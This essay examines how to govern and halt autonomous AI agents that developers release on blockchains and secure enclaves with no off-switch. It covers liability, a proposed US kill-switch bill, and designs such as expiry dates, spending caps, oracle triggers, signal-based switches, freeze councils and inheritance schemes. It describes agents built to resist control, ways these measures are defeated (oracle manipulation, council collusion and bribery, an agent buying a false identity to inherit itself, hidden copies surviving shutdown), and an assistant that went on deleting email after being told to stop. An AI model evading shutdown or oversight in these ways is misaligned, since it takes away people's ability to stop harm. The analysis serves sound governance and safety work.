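They argue that no country's law fully applies to an agent on a worldwide network. But the people and machines involved always have a physical location. A Dutch court convicted the Tornado Cash developer Alexey Pertsev even though Ethereum runs on computers worldwide. Borders matter more when officials try to stop an agent that can move, because it can keep running in any country whose authorities won't help. The American bill would let the department investigate abroad, but only as far as other applicable law allows.

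The technical reason is that these agents are designed to resist outside control. An order to stop the agent may therefore achieve nothing, but a rule about release could still work. The hobbyist can comply with a ban on destroying the keys by simply keeping them. Her agent's resistance is also incomplete, since the agent still needs working machines and money to rent them.

Enforcement is harder, because regulators may identify and punish the person who released an agent and still be unable to stop it. Punishment also does little to deter anonymous developers or compensate victims. If the hobbyist's agent causes $5 million of losses and she has $50,000, her victims can recover at most 1% of what they lost.

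The remaining reason is that an agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, fine it or charge it with a crime. The same is true of a dog, and the law holds its owner responsible. American courts can also hear cases against property itself, such as a ship or a holding of cryptocurrency, although seizing cryptocurrency requires its key or an issuer who can freeze it. Victims can therefore still have a defendant. The hobbyist chose to release the agent, and under the reasoning in Pertsev's case that choice could count against her. But a court might be less willing to convict someone whose experiment turned harmful a year after she had left it alone.

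A willing creator can also provide a legal person to answer for the agent. Hu and colleagues report that Andy Ayrey, who created the chatbot Truth Terminal, considered setting up a charitable trust to hold the chatbot's assets, with a board of trustees to guide its development. They add that a developer who wants no oversight would not create such a trust.

### Responsibility spread across many parties

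Even when the law can reach everyone involved, it may be unclear who should be held responsible. Hu and Rong argue that responsibility spreads across designers, infrastructure providers, the people who govern protocols, and "economic participants", which would include buyers of an agent's token.

They divide the technology into six layers: physical cables, internet protocols, the blockchain, the network that rents out machines, the enclave, and the agent. The companies and people who run each layer have a good reason not to answer for what happens in the layers above. A cable company carries traffic without reading it. The owner of a rented machine cannot see what runs inside an enclave, and the chip maker, by design, cannot look inside remotely either. The agent, at the top, cannot bear legal responsibility.

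Hu and Rong compare this to what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that none of them meets the usual conditions for blame, such as having intended or foreseen it. Thompson was writing about organisations, where an investigator can follow decisions up a hierarchy, but the companies behind an agent's layers may have no hierarchy connecting them. Earlier writers on responsibility for AI assumed that somebody could still switch the system off while others argued about blame, and Hu and Rong stress that this may no longer be true.

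Their account is convincing for an agent that hundreds of people build, fund and launch together, but less so for the hobbyist. She decided to release the agent and destroy the keys. Her hosts each contributed only a little, by selling some computing time to a stranger, and that does not make her own contribution any smaller.

Having a good reason not to monitor everything doesn't excuse ignoring a specific warning. Under EU law, a hosting company is generally not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but it can lose that protection if it learns of the material and fails to act. Lawmakers could treat the owners of rented machines similarly, since an owner can cut a machine's power without seeing inside its enclave. Finding the right machine would be difficult, though the rental network's payment records might help.

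After the US blacklisted Tornado Cash in 2022, many of the operators who add blocks to Ethereum used services that left out its transactions, and the network did not penalise them. Hu and Rong therefore go too far when they write that a blockchain's operators cannot refuse particular transactions without breaking its rules and paying a penalty. The refusals only delayed the transactions, however, because other operators included them in later blocks. This supports a weaker version of their claim, that each operator can refuse an agent's transactions but no single refusal stops the agent.

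One of their main examples, Spore.fun, also had identifiable people in charge. They describe it as close to maximally sovereign, but by their own earlier account its developers had a kill switch. A court should check who can actually stop an agent before accepting that nobody can answer for it.

Action against one layer can also hurt people who have nothing to do with the agent. If a regulator closed a rental network to stop the hobbyist's agent, every other customer would lose access to the machines they rent. Freezing one wallet at an exchange that verifies its customers' identities does much less damage, so regulators have reason to try that first.

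### A required switch in the hands of censors

Developers who oppose stop requirements argue that a government able to order a shutdown will sometimes use that power against speech it dislikes. The American bill has drawn a similar complaint from outside the crypto world. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026), a column from the conservative site Townhall, warns in its headline that the government could shut down AI technology "on a whim".

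That overstates the bill. The department would first have to determine that a covered incident had occurred and consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. It would also have to report each order to Congress. But it would still have wide discretion. The bill sets no minimum level of harm for loss of control, so an incident like Summer Yue's, in which her assistant kept deleting email after she told it to stop, might qualify if the model and its maker met the bill's thresholds.

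The bill gives a company 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, which stays in force in the meantime. If the department does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill gives the company's users no such rights, so a newspaper that relied on the model would depend on the company to fight the order.

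Another provision comes closer to censorship. Companies would have to be able to suspend accounts that the department identifies as likely to break the law or the company's terms of service, which often forbid legal speech. The bill requires only the ability to suspend these accounts, but an emergency order could require a company to use it.

The bill's sponsors have defended it on safety grounds. Rep. Ted Lieu wants the government to have "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (Lieu's office, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). Moran says stewardship means "making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build" (PYMNTS, *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*). Neither statement answers the worry about censorship, because humans would still be in control if the government misused the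 switch. A better reply would separate the two things the bill combines. Congress could require companies to keep an off-switch but let the government order its use only with a judge's approval, except in the most urgent cases.

The bill's high thresholds already protect small publishers. The bill would not cover a dissident who releases an agent to publish banned documents, just as it would not cover the hobbyist. If Congress lowered the thresholds to cover the hobbyist, the bill would probably cover the dissident too, because both would have destroyed their keys.

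## Kill conditions set at launch and other shared controls

A developer may want to give up her own off-switch without releasing an agent that nobody can stop. One option is a kill condition, a rule fixed at launch that halts the agent when a stated event occurs, without anyone having to decide at the time. She can also let a group decide whether to stop the agent, or arrange for an heir to take over control when she dies.

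Code alone cannot unplug a computer, but a rule in a smart contract can block the agent's orders and withhold its money, and a rule inside an enclave can end the program running there. Costanza, the charity agent, would stop completely if its contract no longer paid anyone to run the model, but an agent with its own wallet and a rented server could keep running after losing access to a contract.

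The table compares six arrangements by the operator powers they restore (taking the agent's money, altering it, reading its secrets or halting it).

| Arrangement | What sets it off | Power it restores |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | A date passes | None, since nobody chooses when the agent halts |
| Spending cap | A payment would exceed the limit | None |
| Measured event | An oracle reports the event | Halting, for anyone who can influence the measurement |
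| Missing signal | An expected message does not arrive | Depends on what the silence triggers |
| Council | Enough members sign | Halting, and more if members can change the program |
| Handover | A registry accepts that the owner has died | Whatever powers the owner had, for her heir |

### Expiry dates and spending caps

An expiry date is hard to fake if the rule takes the time from a blockchain, where many computers check the timestamps. It is weaker inside an enclave, because the host normally controls the clock and could keep reporting an earlier date. Nobody can use an expiry date for extortion. But if an agent with a one-year life starts committing fraud on day 10, the rule leaves it running for another 355 days. The agent could also move its money to a new wallet before the deadline unless the contract prevents this.

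Some developers instead set the off-switch to expire. Balancer, an exchange run by smart contracts, could pause many of its pools of money only for a limited time after launch. In November 2025, attackers used a rounding error to take more than $100 million, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). Balancer said many of the pools were "outside the pause window", quoted in FXStreet's *DeFi platforms face scrutiny after $120 million Balancer hack* (2025). ForkLog reports that a monitoring system automatically paused a newer set of pools, which avoided heavy losses.

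Code that has run safely for years can still contain an exploitable error, so a long safe record is a weak reason to let the power to pause the code expire. Balancer's error had been there for years, and attackers had become better at exploiting such errors. Trail of Bits had reported the rounding problem in 2021 but could not tell then whether anyone could profit from it.

A spending cap limits losses without anyone having to notice that something is wrong. Suppose a contract lets an agent spend at most 1% of its remaining treasury a day. If the agent wastes the full amount every day, it loses 7% of the treasury in a week and 63% in 100 days. The cap gives people time to intervene, but achieves little if nobody can. It also doesn't stop the agent from sending harmful messages.

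A cap gives little protection if an attacker can get the key that raises it. Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, had withdrawal limits, but in April 2026 an attacker gained administrator powers and relaxed them. The attacker then made 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes, taking $285 million, according to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026). If a cap is meant to restrain an agent permanently, nobody, including the agent, should be able to raise it quickly.

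### Halting on a measured event

Spore.fun's rule about falling market value is an example of a kill condition that depends on a measurement. The designer has to choose something a program can check, such as whether a treasury has lost 20% of its value in a day. Whether the agent has cheated someone is much harder to check, and a successful fraud would not trigger the treasury rule because it makes the treasury grow. The designer also has to define harm before anyone has seen what the agent does, so the rule will miss kinds of harm she did not think of.

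False alarms limit how sensitive the rule can be. Suppose a real emergency occurs on one day in 1,000, and the rule gives a false alarm on one day in 100. It will then halt the agent about ten times by mistake for each real emergency. A rule like this should only pause the agent until somebody investigates, because permanent shutdown needs a trigger that is almost never wrong.

People can also manipulate the measurement. Before the theft from Drift, the attacker created a worthless token and traded it back and forth to build a price history near $1. After gaining administrator powers, the attacker switched Drift to an oracle they controlled and raised the token's reported price further. Someone could similarly raise or lower the price that a kill condition depends on, such as the one Spore.fun uses.

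Taking the middle value of seven independent oracles helps, because a manipulator has to corrupt four of them. It helps much less if all seven get their price from the same small market.

### When a regular signal stops

Phala (2025) worked with Fairblock, a company that builds encryption tools for blockchains, to develop a way to recover an agent's money if its enclave shuts down for good. A program in the enclave encrypts the agent's private key and regularly sends the encrypted copy to a smart contract. Each submission also shows that the enclave is still working. If the submissions stop, the contract lets a pre-approved address request the key. The computers in Fairblock's network, each holding only a share of the decryption secret, then jointly decrypt the key.

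Fairblock's *Unstoppable and Unruggable AI Agents*, the notes published with the code, sets the interval between signals at one month. If the enclave goes silent, someone gets the agent's key, but this does not halt the agent. An agent that is robbing people can keep sending its monthly signal, and the contract will treat it as healthy.

The machine's owner can cause the silence by unplugging the machine or blocking its messages for a month. If she also controls the approved address, she can then take the agent's money, the theft that an "unruggable" agent is supposed to prevent. The address could instead belong to a group whose members must agree before using it. A safer option, which both companies mention, is to release the key only to a new enclave running the same program. The agent could then recover from a crash without anyone being able to take its money.

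A developer can build an agent that runs only while people keep sending it a signal. Trains use a similar device, called a dead man's switch, which applies the brakes if the driver lets go of a lever. The person who sends the signal can stop the agent by not sending it. If she is ill or in prison, a good agent might stop by accident. A thief with her signing key could keep a harmful agent running. If the signal is monthly, the agent also has up to a month to do harm after she decides to stop it.

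### A council of seven

A freeze council is a group of key-holders who can halt an agent only if a set number of them agree. Suppose it has seven members. Each is corrupt with probability 0.1 and answers an emergency call with probability 0.8, independently of the others. If five signatures are needed, the chance that enough members are corrupt to halt a good agent is

21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.0002

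The terms give the chances that exactly five, six and seven members are corrupt, and 21 is the number of ways to choose five people out of seven. A similar sum gives the chance that too few members answer.

| Signatures needed | Corrupt members can halt a good agent | Too few answer an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 15% |
| 6 | 0.0006% | 42% |

A high threshold prevents abuse but makes the council less reliable, so the best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of failure does. The agent used earlier to value an off-switch has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50, and abuse of the switch is worth −10. The agent's expected value is 8.49 with a threshold of three, 8.78 with four and 8.26 with five, compared with 4 if nobody can stop it.

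If members collude, the chance of abuse is much higher than these figures. Suppose three members work for the same company, and there is a 10% chance that all three are corrupt and a 90% chance that all three are honest. The chance of abuse rises from 2.6% to 10.3% with a threshold of three, and from 0.02% to 0.5% with a threshold of five. If there is also a 1% chance that one event, such as a hack of software they all use, compromises everyone, no threshold can bring the risk of abuse below 1%.

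Absences can be linked too, for example if most members live in the same time zone and are asleep. Members can also take bribes to do nothing. If a halt needs five signatures, three members can block it by refusing to sign, whereas if it needs only three signatures, blocking it takes five members. L2BEAT, a group that assesses the security of blockchain systems, describes in its *Stages update* how the foundation behind one network could in principle have stolen users' funds by bribing four of 13 council members not to intervene.

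A council could also send the regular signal that keeps an agent running. If five of the seven members had to sign every month, the agent would run for about seven months on average before too few signed. If three signatures were enough, the chance of an accidental halt would be about 5% a year. A monthly renewal therefore needs a low threshold or a grace period of several days for late signatures.

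### What councils on Ethereum do

Several such councils already protect rollups, networks that process transactions cheaply outside Ethereum and post the results to it. If a flaw in a rollup's code endangers users' money, its council can replace the code. The thresholds below come from L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026).

| Rollup | Signatures needed | Members who can block by refusing |
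|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum | 9 of 12 | 4 |
| Optimism | 10 of 13 | 4 |
| Celo | 6 of 8 | 3 |
| Taiko | 7 of 9 | 3 |

All of these require at least 75% of members to approve a decision, mainly because a council that can replace a rollup's code could also steal. Base is a rollup run by the exchange Coinbase. Its *Security Council* adds that enough members to block a decision must come from outside the company that operates the rollup. With the probabilities used for the council of seven, a council like Arbitrum's would almost never be corrupt enough to act wrongly, but it would fail to act about 21% of the time.

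These councils are also slow. Arbitrum's members check each proposal with their own tools, and L2BEAT reports that an action takes at least 24 hours on average. The thief emptied Drift in minutes. L2BEAT therefore recommends letting someone who can act quickly pause the system and keeping the council for decisions that need checking. On Optimism, the foundation can pause the system on its own, but the pause expires after six months. The council can end it sooner, and the foundation cannot pause again without the council's approval.

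*The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (Buterin, 2025) proposes a similar control, in which any single council member could delay withdrawals from a rollup for a week or two while the others decide what to do. The council of seven has a 52% chance of including at least one corrupt member, so letting one member pause the agent indefinitely would be too dangerous. If each member could impose one two-day pause before needing the others' consent, all seven acting in turn could interrupt the agent for at most two weeks in total.

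Buterin also calculates when a rollup should stop letting its council overrule its code. He assumes that each of eight members fails with probability 0.1 and that six must agree. If the code fails with probability f, the rollup as a whole fails with probability of about

0.038f + 0.000023

The first term is the chance that the code fails and so many members have also failed that the council can't correct it. The second is the chance that six or more members fail and force a wrong result. Without the council, the rollup fails with probability f. On these figures, removing the council reduces the risk only if f is below about one in 41,000.

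No test could show that a language model is that reliable. But if there is a 1% chance that one event compromises the whole council, removing the council is safer once f falls below about 1%. Buterin acknowledges that members could collude or be compromised by the same hack. The case for a council therefore depends on both how independent its members are and how risky the agent is.

A council also has to keep working when members lose their keys or become inactive. If three people in a council of seven lose their keys, the remaining four cannot reach a threshold of five signatures. Optimism uses a program that removes inactive members and adjusts the number of signatures required to keep the 75% threshold, according to a guide that Michael Lewellen co-wrote for the security firm OpenZeppelin. Whoever can change the program may also be able to abolish the council. The team behind another rollup,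 Scroll, dissolved its council without a vote by the users' organisation.

### A power that can only halt

In April 2026 Arbitrum's council froze 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, that a thief had taken from the crypto project Kelp DAO. According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the members added a function that could send a transaction as if it came from the thief's address. They used it to move the ether to an address that only a vote of Arbitrum's token-holders can unlock, then removed the function.

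Most people who replied to the announcement approved, but some asked for published rules on when the council may do this. One pointed out that the council could impersonate other addresses in the same way. A council with this power could take an agent's money as well as halt it.

The frozen ether also attracted legal claims. The Defiant's *Court greenlights Arbitrum DAO vote to move $71M in recovered Kelp ETH* reports that a law firm representing people with court judgments against North Korea and Iran served a notice restricting the ether's transfer. Token-holders voted 91% in favor of releasing the money to a fund for victims, but the court's order initially prevented this, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026).

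Drift shows what can happen when a powerful council has a low threshold. Any two of the council's five members could immediately change the platform's administrator. BlockSec found that the attacker had tricked two members into signing transactions in advance, using a feature of Solana that keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely. If their signatures could only have halted withdrawals, the same trick would have caused an interruption rather than a loss of $285 million.

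A halt-only power can therefore have a lower threshold than a power over code or money. A developer can build one by giving the council a function that makes the agent's contract refuse new orders, but no function that pays anyone or changes the code. Users should still be able to withdraw their deposits during a halt.

A corrupt council could profit even from this power by demanding a fee to restart the agent, or by betting that the price of its token will fall and then halting it. A halt can also cost users money if the agent has loans to repay or investments to sell.

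### Maker's shutdown, which cost money to use

Maker, a lending system now called Sky, tried to discourage abuse of its off-switch by making it expensive to use. Maker issues Dai, a stablecoin backed by other cryptocurrencies. Holders of its voting token, MKR, could shut the system down by depositing enough MKR in a contract that destroyed the tokens. MakerDAO's *The Emergency Shutdown Process for Multi-Collateral Dai (MCD)* explains that Dai holders could then exchange their coins for a share of the backing, which might be worth more or less than $1 per coin. The system's developers intended the switch for a serious bug or a hostile majority of voters.

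The threshold was originally 50,000 MKR and later 150,000. *Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold* calculates whether an attacker could profit from triggering a shutdown. At $1,500 each, 150,000 MKR would cost $225 million. The attacker could also borrow 110,000 MKR, sell them, and buy them back after the shutdown. If the price fell to $75, this would earn 110,000 × $1,425, or about $157 million, leaving a loss of $68 million.

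The cost also deterred honest holders. Someone who learned of a serious bug would do better to sell her MKR than to destroy it for everyone's benefit. The expense might not deter a government, though. Voters could also disable the switch if they saw deposits building up, and Sky's *Emergency Shutdown* warns that the early depositors would then have lost their MKR for nothing.

A proposal described by Sky (2025) disabled the switch by setting the required amount to infinity, and the documentation now marks the switch as deprecated. For an agent, a refundable deposit would be a better deterrent. A person who called for a halt would lose the deposit only if a later review found no good reason for the call, though someone would have to carry out that review.

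### Handing an agent to an heir

An owner's death can leave an agent running with nobody responsible for it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes an imagined technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. When a registry records the owner's death, the heir can claim the agent. If no heir does, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a commons that people govern together.

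The heir gets whatever powers the owner had. If the owner had destroyed her keys, the heir inherits responsibility for an agent that the heir cannot stop. The arrangement also doesn't address harm the agent causes while its owner is alive.

The paper then describes two ways its design could be abused. Criminals could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and take her agents. Someone with the owner's keys could also conceal her death and keep the agents' income. A waiting period in which the owner can prove she is alive helps with the first problem but not the second.

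An agent could inherit itself by buying a false human identity and naming that identity as its heir. Stricter identity checks make this harder but also make a convincing false identity more valuable. Nobody can force developers to adopt the standard, so those who want ownerless agents can ignore it.

### Proving that an agent has stopped

One builder warned Hu and colleagues that permanent shutdown is hard to prove. This is true even for an agent in an enclave, because attestation covers only one machine and cannot show that no copy is running elsewhere.

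An enclave could sign a final notice that it is about to erase the agent's keys, but outsiders would also need to know that no backup exists. The Phala–Fairblock scheme deliberately stores an encrypted backup key on a blockchain, where it stays. To make that backup useless, enough of the computers that hold shares of the decryption key would have to destroy their shares, and they cannot easily prove that they have done so.

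Running out of money doesn't prove that an agent has stopped for good either. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* points out that anyone can revive a bankrupt agent, even decades later, by topping up its wallet.

Proving that an agent has lost a particular power is much easier. If a contract permanently rejects the agent's orders, anyone can check this on the blockchain, and the rejection applies to every copy that uses the same key. A copy could still open a new wallet and start again, but without the treasury or reputation tied to the old one. A kill condition is therefore most convincing for an agent like Costanza, which can act only through its contract, and least convincing for one that can rent servers and copy itself.

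### Does any switch defeat the purpose?

Builders object that any switch defeats the purpose of these agents, because it requires users to trust people again. A government can pressure a council's members, and the lawsuit over the ether frozen on Arbitrum shows that courts will take an interest in what a council controls.

If an agent is made unstoppable to prevent theft, a council that can only halt it does not defeat that purpose, and users can read the council's powers in the contract before they deposit anything. For an agent that publishes banned documents, an expiry date or a spending cap is more suitable than a council, because a censor would have nobody to threaten. However, nobody could stop that agent early if it started publishing private medical records instead.

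Safety researchers can object that a fixed rule cannot replace judgement, because a rule written at launch cannot account for a new kind of fraud or a change in the law. This objection matters less for an agent whose only dangerous power is spending money, because a spending cap limits harm even if the harm goes undetected. For an agent that can also send messages or run code, no list of measurable events is likely to cover everything that could go wrong.

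Rollups are a possible model for combining rules with judgement. In the most independent kind of rollup Buterin describes, the council may act only when there is proof of a bug, such as two separate checking programs giving different answers, and it may only choose between those answers. An agent's contract could similarly pause the agent when two independent monitors disagree about a payment, then let a council decide whether to allow the payment. Restricting the council to these disagreements limits abuse, but also prevents it from acting if both monitors miss the same harm.
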